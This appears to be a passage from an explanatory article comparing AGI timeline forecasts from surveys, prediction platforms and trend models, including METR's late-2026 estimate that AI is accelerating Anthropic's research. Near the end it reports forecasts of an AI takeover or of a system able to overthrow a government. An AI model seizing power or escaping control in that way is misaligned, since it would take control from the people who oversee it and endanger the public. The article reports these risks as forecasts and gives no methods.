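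In her FAQ for AI Impacts, Grace replies that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but suggested a rate of around 10% for mailings to more than 20,000 people. The larger survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%. But a normal response rate doesn't rule out bias, and her other evidence is more useful.

The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It offered $50, which should attract people with no special interest in the subject. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few can have quit because the questions about human extinction annoyed them. Only about 10% had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought about these impacts little or very little gave a median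 chance of 5% for human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control over the future, the same as the median for all respondents.

This is good evidence that worried researchers did not produce the 5% median, but it doesn't show that interest and opinion are unrelated. Grace and colleagues report that 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought about them little. A survey that attracted too many of the first group would therefore exaggerate some of its results.

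In the forum discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, tried to estimate how much uneven response rates could have skewed the result. About 40% of respondents had given at least a 10% chance to extinction or something as bad. For the true share among all the researchers surveyed to be 20%, worried researchers would have to be roughly three times as likely to reply as the others. The largest differences in response rate that AI Impacts had measured between groups, such as academics and people in industry, were about 1.5 times. Christiano thought an effect of that size was more plausible, which would put the true share between 30% and 50%.

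A similar calculation suggests that the HLMI date does not depend heavily on the 7.6% of respondents who said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive. If all of them had been certain it would come by 2047, removing them would lower the average probability for that year from 50% to about 46% and move the 50% date later by a few years. The known differences between people who replied and people who did not also matter little. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were less likely to reply, but citation count had no significant effect on dates. Researchers who had studied in Asia, who expect HLMI earlier, were also somewhat less likely to reply, so correcting for this would make the date slightly earlier.

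Grace accepts that some bias probably remains, and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether their answers differ. Blake raises a different problem. People become AI researchers partly because they think AI is promising, so even if every author replied, the respondents would still be a group inclined to expect progress.

### What a survey median can show

A survey median is most useful for comparing one survey with another. If AI Impacts asks the same questions in the same formats and combines the answers in the same way, many of the distortions should affect each survey about equally. The move from 2060 to 2047 is therefore better evidence about researchers' opinions than either date is about when HLMI will arrive. Whether one uses the average or the median, the survey also shows that a large share of the profession takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within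 a few decades.

The median is a poor guide to the year a milestone will be reached. Grace and colleagues write that if small changes in wording greatly change the answers, even the combined answer to any one question may be inaccurate. Blake recommends giving a range of years and using both milestones. He also notes that the forecasts are hard to check because they concern what a leading laboratory could do if it chose to. Completing a task early would show that a forecast was too late, but it is harder to show that one was too early, because if nobody has done the task by the predicted date, perhaps nobody tried.

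At least one forecast already looks much too late. In the December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. One early success would not refute the whole forecast. A larger sample would not have brought the median date closer to 2026, because it would only have measured the researchers' opinion more precisely.

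## Panels of forecasters and prediction platforms

AI researchers know the technology, but few have practice at forecasting, so two projects look for that practice elsewhere. The Forecasting Research Institute puts questions to a standing panel that includes superforecasters. The website Metaculus lets anyone forecast and publishes the combined result. In 2026, their dates for a 50% chance of AGI ranged from late 2030 to about 2057. The two projects use different tests for AGI, but these seem too similar to explain the whole gap. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in who answered.

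### Who sits on the panel

Murphy and colleagues designed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) because little research had systematically mapped what experts and the public believe about AI, and why. The monthly surveys began in June 2025 and are due to continue through 2028.

The largest of the four expert groups is the 119 people who work on AI policy, at organizations such as Brookings and RAND. Another 76 are computer scientists, just over half of them professors, and 76 more work in the AI industry, including 20 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The remaining 68 are economists. Computer scientists therefore make up less than a quarter of the experts, whereas everyone in the AI Impacts surveys had published AI research.

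In addition to experts, the panel includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had been unusually engaged in earlier studies, and the institute weights their answers to match the US population. Weighting can correct for differences in age or education, but not for the group's enthusiasm for answering surveys.

The experts' forecasts differed little by profession. For the first three waves, the institute compared the four expert groups on every question where one answer clearly meant faster progress than another. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would have produced about 20. Economists were not noticeably more skeptical than people in the industry. Experts within each profession disagreed widely. The public differed from the experts more consistently, expecting less progress in 71% of comparisons.

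### The eighth wave

The AGI dates come from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The human standard is fixed at 2025 performance, so it does not rise if professionals improve by using AI. A footnote in the institute's announcement describes the milestone more loosely, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, so the dates are best quoted with the survey's full definition.

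The superforecasters and the experts both gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. The median date was 2047 among the superforecasters and 2050 among the experts.

Both dates are forecasts of when most panelists will agree that AGI exists. A vote can settle that question without anyone having to test a machine in every occupation. But the surveys are due to end in 2028, and a panelist who is 50 today would be 124 in 2100, so the forecasters had to imagine a future panel and guess how easily it would be convinced. A majority could be convinced too early by a system that impresses people but fails in a few occupations.

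### Removing the condition

Because the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, the overall chance by any year is the conditional chance multiplied by 0.8.

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2057 | about 62.5% | about 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 50 divided by 80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the panel's 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so a straight line between those points puts the unconditional median in 2057. The median is probably slightly earlier, because the panel's conditional chance takes 11 years to rise from 25% to 50% and 15 years to rise from 50% to 75%, and a curve that flattens this way lies above the straight line.

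The unconditional median is sensitive to the panel's 80% chance of AGI this century. With the same conditional dates, it would be 2053 if the panel had said 90% and 2063 if it had said 70%. The institute's announcement does not give quartiles for the superforecasters, but if their curve has the same shape as the experts' and is three years earlier, their unconditional median is about 2054.

This calculation treats the group's median answers as though one person had given them. Half the experts gave a chance of 80% or more and half gave a date of 2050 or earlier, but these need not be the same half. Suppose three panelists answer 95% and 2050, 80% and 2070, and 60% and 2040. Their medians are 80% and 2050, like LEAP's, yet none of them gave that pair of answers. A panelist who thinks AGI has only a 20% chance of arriving this century must still name a year for the conditional question, and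 that year counts as much as anyone else's, even though that panelist's own forecast has no 50% date before 2100. A better method would work out each panelist's unconditional date from their own two answers and then take the median. The group medians are not enough to tell whether that date would be before or after 2057.

### What pulls the date earlier and later

The panel's other forecasts suggest some reasons for its AGI date. Panelists expect fast progress in software, which favors an early date. METR, an independent evaluator, rates AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would succeed at 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028, and the public said 2037.

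The experts therefore put about twenty years between AI that can reliably do a day's programming and AI that meets their AGI test. They seem to expect that mastering the full range of occupations will take the longest. The test covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single one that is hard to automate would delay AGI, however good machines become at writing code. Programming may also be unusually easy to automate, because a machine can run its code to see whether it works, while a lawyer or manager often waits months to learn whether a decision was right.

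The panel may be too cautious even about software. Its median expert expected AI to handle 3.4-hour tasks by the end of 2026, but METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on May 8, before the survey closed. Benchmark results had also outpaced most of the panel's short-term forecasts in late 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

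Governments could push LEAP's AGI date later, because a system that nobody can buy does not meet the panel's test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the panel's ninth wave, in which panelists estimated when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance by 2030. Those who expected a restriction early took Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as a sign that AI was already dangerous enough to prompt one. Those who expected it late argued that companies' voluntary restraint takes the place of state action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than its release. A delay of a few months would hardly affect a date near 2050, but a lasting ban on sales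 could hold back LEAP's AGI date for years after a company had such a system internally.

Panelists rated how much AI will likely change society by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Experts gave a 35% chance of Level 8, which includes electricity, 24% of Level 9, which includes agriculture, and 11% of Level 10, comparable to the rise of humans. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered the question nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, narrowing the gap between the two groups.

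These answers fit poorly with the AGI forecast. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, but the calculation above puts their chance of recognized AGI by then at only about 20%. Part of the difference may come from comparing average answers to one question with median answers to another. Or panelists may think AI could transform society without matching strong professionals in every office job.

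The Forecasting Research Institute has not published a newer AGI date in its announcements of the following two waves, so the panel's 2050 forecast dates from the spring of 2026. Panelists gave it before the mathematical results of that September and October, which might have changed some minds. The ninth wave dealt with risks, and the tenth, which closed on July 7, dealt with benefits, including longer lives. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected US life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and 85 if it is slow, compared with 79 now.

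### Metaculus

Matthew Barnett (2020) wrote the main AGI question on Metaculus, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, which about 1,900 people have answered. In 2020 their median date was about fifty years away. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity that focuses on AI risk, puts the February 2026 forecast at a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In the second half of 2026, the median was November 8, 2030, with half the probability between March 2028 and October 2036.

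The exact day of the Metaculus median for AGI means nothing, and the year has shifted too. The median was April 2030 in early 2025, slipped to October 2033 by that October, and has since moved most of the way back. Comparing only the first and latest figures would hide nearly all of this movement, while starting in October 2025 would show AGI coming three years closer without the earlier delay.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* lists the question's four conditions, all of which one unified system must meet. The system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to identify it as a machine and can send it text, images and audio. It must also show general robotic skill, such as assembling a model car from instructions, and score highly on a broad set of exam questions and a set of programming problems.

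80,000 Hours considers this test too hard in one way and too easy in another. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so the model-car condition could remain unmet even after AI can do most remote jobs. But none of the four conditions involves working independently for a long time or having an original scientific idea, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs. LEAP's test requires no robotics but does require competence in every desk job. Neither test is therefore a stricter version of the other, and it isn't obvious which a machine would pass first.

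Manifold, where people bet play money, runs a market on the same question with the same conditions. Its forecast was 2036. That figure is a probability-weighted average, which very late dates affect more than they affect a median, so the two sites may disagree less than their headline dates suggest. Other Manifold markets define AGI as AI that can in theory perform any intellectual task a human can. *Forecasting AGI*, a comparison of the two sites, suggests that differences in the conditions could explain why those markets and Metaculus diverge.

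Metaculus also has a question about the time between "weakly general" AI, which has an easier test, and the first superintelligent AI. Its 357 forecasters gave a median of 28 months, and the middle half of the forecast runs from about 8 months to almost ten years. A similar Metaculus question about a superintelligent "oracle" had a median of 22 months in October 2025.

The median date for weakly general AI is September 2027. Adding 28 months gives January 2030, which would put superintelligence ten months before the site's date for general AI. Adding medians from separate questions is a rough method, and far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence. But the result isn't necessarily a mistake, because a machine could outthink every human and still fail Barnett's test if it had no robot body able to assemble a model car.

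### Older forecasts that used the same test

Two earlier groups forecast AGI using the Metaculus conditions, so differing definitions cannot explain the large gap between their dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the first, a tournament that brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022. Participants forecast long-term dangers to humanity, argued about them in teams and wrote down the main arguments. The organizers rewarded persuasive argument as well as accuracy. Thirty-three superforecasters answered the AGI question, and their median answer was a 25% chance by 2048.

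The second was Samotsvety, a group of exceptionally successful forecasters who had studied AI much more closely. In 2023 they gave AGI about a 28% chance by 2030. Both groups had earned their reputations through accurate forecasts, and both used the same test for AGI, yet their dates for roughly the same probability were 18 years apart.

Some of that difference is due to timing. ChatGPT came out after the tournament ended, and Samotsvety's dates had been considerably later in 2022. The tournament's superforecasters also underestimated how fast the computing power used to train AI would grow. But timing can't explain all of the difference, because LEAP's superforecasters answered in 2026, after several years of rapid progress, and still gave 2047. Their answers imply about a 40% chance by that year, compared with the 25% chance by 2048 that the tournament's superforecasters gave on a different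 test. Superforecasters' estimates have shifted, but much less than Metaculus's.

### The safety leaders' survey

The organizers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed attendees in February. Fifty-nine let the organizers publish their answers. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the middle half of their dates fell between 2031 and 2036. The latest date was 2045, five years before LEAP's conditional median and twelve years before its unconditional one.

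The summit's definition of AGI was a system that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone had adopted it. This is close to the AI Impacts definition of full automation of labor, except that it leaves out the hardest tenth of roles. In 2023, AI researchers' combined forecast for full automation of labor was 2116. Several summit respondents said they would have given earlier dates for purely mental work, because robots would be the last obstacle, and one put the difference at one to three years.

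The agreement among the 59 respondents is unusual, given how widely AI researchers and LEAP's experts disagree. Each respondent's confidence is less clear, because the survey collected only a 50% date and, from 48 of them, a 25% date. The median 25% date was 2030.

### How selection changes the date

Critics of the summit survey objected that the organizers had invited people who already shared certain views. One organizer replied that this was fair for an event about existential risk. The choice was reasonable, but it limits what readers can infer from the guests' average date. People who expect AGI late in the century have less reason to make AI safety their career, so fewer of them become leaders in the field.

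This effect can shift the median forecast even if nobody exaggerates or reasons badly. Suppose that 30% of specialists expect AGI by 2035 and 70% expect it later. If those in the first group are three times as likely to go into AI safety, they make up 90 of every 160 safety specialists, or 56%. The median safety specialist then expects AGI by 2035, although most specialists do not.

Metaculus has a milder version of the problem. Its forecasters volunteer, and 80,000 Hours thinks they are unusually interested in AI. People with no strong view on AI have little reason to visit the question, and even less to return and update their answer.

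Superforecasters may lean the other way, toward dates that are too late. They earned the title by predicting political and economic events over short periods, when things usually stay much as they are. Their habits may work badly for a technology that could change suddenly, and 80,000 Hours notes that their skill may not carry over to it. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress more than the other groups he scored. This weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters' AGI date over the others because of their record, though it doesn't prove that the date is too late.

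The leaders of AI companies have given the earliest dates. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that AGI might take five to ten years. 80,000 Hours points out that people who doubt AI seldom end up running AI companies, and that those who do run them need to raise money. It also argues against dismissing these leaders, since they see new systems first and had been among the most accurate about recent progress. The industry members of LEAP, about a quarter of whom work at leading companies, gave forecasts much like those of the other experts. Great optimism therefore seems more common among the leaders of these companies than in the industry generally, although 20 employees are a small sample.

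### What forecasters stand to gain

Metaculus scores its forecasters, which should encourage honest and careful answers, but on the AGI question the reward may come very late. The question is scheduled to close in December 2199, and a forecaster who expects AGI in 2080 will probably not live to see the result, while one who expects it in 2028 could soon be proved right. Manifold's traders have a similar problem, because a bet on a distant date ties up their play money for decades. If this discourages people who expect late dates from taking part, both sites' forecasts will skew early, though nobody has measured by how much.

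Nobody scored the forecasts in the summit survey or rewarded respondents for accuracy, and many respondents work for organizations that could raise money more easily if AGI were close. But they may have been franker than a chief executive speaking in public, since the organizers did not attach names to the answers.

A question's wording can also mislead people who read the results. LEAP's early waves described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* objected that respondents had to choose among these three scenarios even though reality might match none of them. The institute had also reported that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance, but it had asked them what share of the panel would eventually choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. A panelist could answer 23% while being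 certain that most colleagues would choose another scenario, so the figure was a forecast of how the panel would vote, not the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected its report in November 2025.

The AGI question does not have this fault, because respondents give the probability that a majority will agree. But forecasters on Metaculus and in the summit survey did not have to assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so their dates should be compared with LEAP's 2057. On that basis, LEAP's experts and Metaculus differ by about 27 years, which is more than it first appears. The one respondent who estimated the effect of leaving out physical work put it at no more than three years. Unless a panel would take decades to recognize AGI, most of the 27 years must reflect a real difference in what the two groups expect.

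## Forecasts built from trends in AI progress

People who forecast with a model have to write down their steps, which survey respondents don't, so anyone can see which assumption produces the date and try a different one. The best-known older models gave dates between 2040 and 2050. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which maintains one of the most detailed current models, concluded that AI would probably take over AI research during 2027.

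The November forecast depends heavily on an estimate of how fast one company is improving its models, and it assumes that nobody slows down on purpose. Some people who accept the estimate still expect later dates.

### From a trend to a date

A modeler needs a measure of progress and an estimate of the level needed to reach the milestone. Many models use "effective compute", the amount of computation that goes into training an AI system, adjusted for better methods. If researchers find a way to get the same result from half the computation, effective compute doubles without any new chips. The modeler then extends the recent trend to the required level to get a date.

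Suppose a milestone needs 10,000 times the effective compute of today's best system. Bigger computers multiply effective compute by a little over three each year, and better methods do the same. Together they multiply it by ten each year, so the milestone is four years away.

The modeler then has to allow for AI speeding up its own development. AI can help find better methods much faster than it can build chip factories and power stations, so the speed-up applies mainly to methods. If AI doubled the pace of progress in methods, effective compute would grow about thirtyfold a year and the wait would fall from four years to two years and eight months. If hardware growth stopped instead and AI gave no extra help, the wait would double to eight years.

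The 10,000 is the hardest number to justify, because nobody has built the machine in question and seen what it takes. If the requirement were 100 million instead, the wait would also double.

### Kurzweil's 2045 and Cotra's biological anchors

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the most famous forecast of this kind in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), by extending the falling price of computation. He expected machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He predicted what he called the Singularity for 2045, when the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. The Singularity is far beyond even superintelligence, so his 2045 date doesn't support the researcher survey's date of 2047 for HLMI, although people often mention the two together. The date to compare with the survey's is 2029, which is now close to what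 many specialists expect.

The price of computation shows how much of it people can afford, but not how much they need to train a given AI system. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much would be needed for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, Cotra's draft report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, based the estimate on comparisons with several processes in nature.

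She based one estimate on the computation a brain performs as a person grows up. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 10^24 in its first thirty years, or roughly a billion seconds. Perhaps a machine could learn as much from the same amount of computation. At the other extreme, she estimated that all the nervous systems in the evolutionary history leading to humans performed about 10^41 operations. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which use the size of the brain to work out how much computation it would take to train a neural network of similar power.

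The highest anchor is 10¹⁷ times the lowest. At the tenfold annual growth in the example above, choosing the highest anchor instead of the lowest would delay the forecast date by 17 years. If each tenfold increase took two years, the delay would be 34 years. Cotra assigned a probability to each anchor, projected hardware prices, spending and methods, and arrived at a median of about 2050. Two years later, she moved it to about 2040.

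One of her reasons for the change was that she had set a lower threshold, since AI able to automate AI research might be enough to bring about the rest. Another was that neural networks had kept improving as companies made them larger. Both reasons are sensible, but the change involved no new measurement of the brain, and it shows how much of the date depended on judgment. There is also no guarantee that a machine will need as much computation as a childhood or the whole of evolution. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts from models built on computing trends have since moved from mid-century to the 2030s, and they recommend that independent researchers test the influential models much more rigorously.

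### The AI Futures Model before November

More recent forecasters have tried to measure what AI systems can do rather than how much computation goes into them. The most popular measure is METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a system can complete. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* extends the long-run trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months, and estimates that AI could complete tasks lasting a week in 2028, a month in 2029 and a year in 2031. Those dates seem to count a year as 8,760 hours. A working year is closer to 2,000 hours, which AI would reach in 2030 on the same trend, or in 2028 if the horizon doubled every four months instead.

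The measurement is also noisy. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, or over two years of progress on the long-run trend. Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed in January that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026. By early March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

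The AI Futures Model uses measures like this to forecast when AI will reach several milestones. The Automated Coder is AI good enough that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The Superhuman AI Researcher meets the same standard for research staff. It needs both coding skill and "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments to run and learn the right lessons from them. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which the group also describes as AI able to automate all white-collar work, comes later. Progress in the model speeds up as AI automates each kind of work.

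The AI Futures Project released the model in December 2025 with dates for full coding automation three to five years later than those from its previous model, in large part because the group assumed a smaller speed-up of AI research in the years before full automation. The group then revised its forecasts several times. The table gives two members' median dates for the Automated Coder.

| Forecast made in | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
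|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for the change in April. Newly tested models had continued a fast trend, so the two men shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four or four and a half. Kokotajlo had also thought an Automated Coder would need a horizon of three years of work, but he lowered that to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

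By August the forecasters had become less confident in time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon amounts to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) includes a version of the uplift forecast that needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months.

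An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the model doubles the excess over 1. The excess was 1 in August and has to reach 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

The arithmetic behind these forecasts is easy to check, but the inputs are uncertain. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a doubling time of two months. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that the company's AI made its technical staff as useful as if they all worked four times as fast. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because developers who valued AI were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay Kokotajlo's forecast for the Automated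 Coder by a year, to May 2029, while starting from 4 would bring it forward to the autumn of 2027.

Lifland and colleagues were somewhat reassured that horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, but they remained very uncertain. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, but his co-author Brendan Halstead did not reach 90% until January 2050, and Lifland not until October 2070. Three months before the group announced its forecast for 2027, two of its members still saw at least a 10% chance that AI would not have automated even programming by 2050, assuming companies moved as fast as the technology allowed.

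### METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress

The evidence that changed their minds came from inside Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main calculation used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025.

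The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not be surprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The restriction to well-specified tasks matters because success at much professional work is harder to define.

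METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Apart from the benchmark scores, readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment for most of the case.

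The scores alone don't establish how much progress has accelerated. METR found an acceleration of 1.4 times, rather than 1.9, when it included models from all developers. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He thinks the company's unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

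Even if AI progress has really accelerated, the cause need not be AI doing research. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests that Anthropic's jump in the spring may have come from catching up after lagging on the index, or from an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not keep repeating. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which hints that it is much larger. The research group Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability, and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Human researchers can produce such a burst of progress without help from AI, and it may fade once they have exploited the new method.

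Counting lines of code can't settle how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were each producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note, METR (2026) calculated that an eightfold increase would make a researcher who used to spend half their time coding about 2.8 times as productive overall, using a standard economic formula that raises 8 to the power of one half. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the gain falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 times, and wordy or barely useful code would reduce it further. The company's progress rises by less than its researchers' productivity, because experiments also need computing power.

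For the same reason, Lifland and colleagues consider METR's result much more striking than a similar gain in staff productivity. They calculate that Anthropic's overall progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. METR's numbers give about the same speedup, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is roughly 0.7, which is added to the baseline of 1.

### The forecast for 2027

The group's earlier forecasts had given almost no weight to such a large effect so soon. Kokotajlo had the earliest dates, and even his August forecast implied less than a 4% chance of it by November. His median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was then the end of 2028. In November, all the authors thought the researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. They estimated the researcher's arrival date in several ways.

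| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that AI company staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only the futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

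Most of these dates fall within about a year of one another, but the methods are less independent than they look in the table. Several use Anthropic's data or reports from people who work at AI companies. If those people overestimate how much AI helps them, or if Anthropic had an unusually good year, most of the dates are too early for the same reason.

The earliest date, in the last row, needs the most caution. The full model simulates many futures from different assumptions, and this date is the median of only those in which AI sped up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. Few futures meet that condition, so the result depends on the model's most extreme settings. If progress sped up for a reason the model leaves out, the remaining futures may match the present and still be wrong about next year. The date moved later when the futures also had to show a speed-up of only 1.2 times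 in May.

Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject urgent. They warned of possible modeling errors and called their search for what had gone wrong "highly preliminary", but they doubt that any error is large enough to change the main conclusion. The December 2025 model had moved its dates later because its authors expected little speed-up before full automation, and METR's estimate contradicts that assumption. This is a good reason to expect earlier dates than the model gave in August, but a weaker reason to trust its new dates to within a few months, since the latest evidence had looked nearly impossible under the same model.

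### What individuals expected at the end of 2026

METR's report prompted several new personal forecasts. The forecasters used different milestones, and some gave a median date while others gave only the probability of an early arrival.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | More than 50% before 2029 |
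| Ege Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, with no slowdown |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Kokotajlo and Erdil, an AI researcher, debated its likelihood in late November. Patel, who hosted the debate, had expected a sharper argument but found that they agreed on a lot (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Both thought a 20% chance was high enough to need a serious plan. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expected AI that year to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly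 human speed.

Erdil is the only person in the table with a median as late as 2040. He has long argued that AI research depends on experiments, and therefore computing power, as much as on clever researchers, so a huge number of artificial researchers would soon be waiting for results. He also defines the endpoint more broadly than the others, so his 2040 median doesn't rule out Kokotajlo's earlier date for superintelligence.

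In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by Patel (2026), Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, estimated a one-in-three chance that an AI system able to overthrow a government will exist within a year if development continues on its current course. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). This figure can be lower because a system might be able to overthrow a government and not do so. The interview helped persuade the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström that enormous changes may be months rather than years away, as he writes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026).

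The autumn's mathematical breakthroughs impressed others more than METR's numbers did. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, sees the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as the start of a major change, according to The News International's *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (2026), and has pointed to 2027. The proof is strong evidence that AI can do the hardest kind of abstract reasoning, but weaker evidence about work whose answers are harder to check.

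Patel's change of mind is informative because he used to stress what AI could not do. He had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic abilities to learn on the job, which makes them much less useful as workers, and he still thinks so. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he replies to a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress he describes. Patel agrees that GPT-6 could not automate all white-collar work. But he expects superintelligence by 2030 because he thinks AI will increasingly improve itself, which could happen even while it remains a frustrating office assistant.

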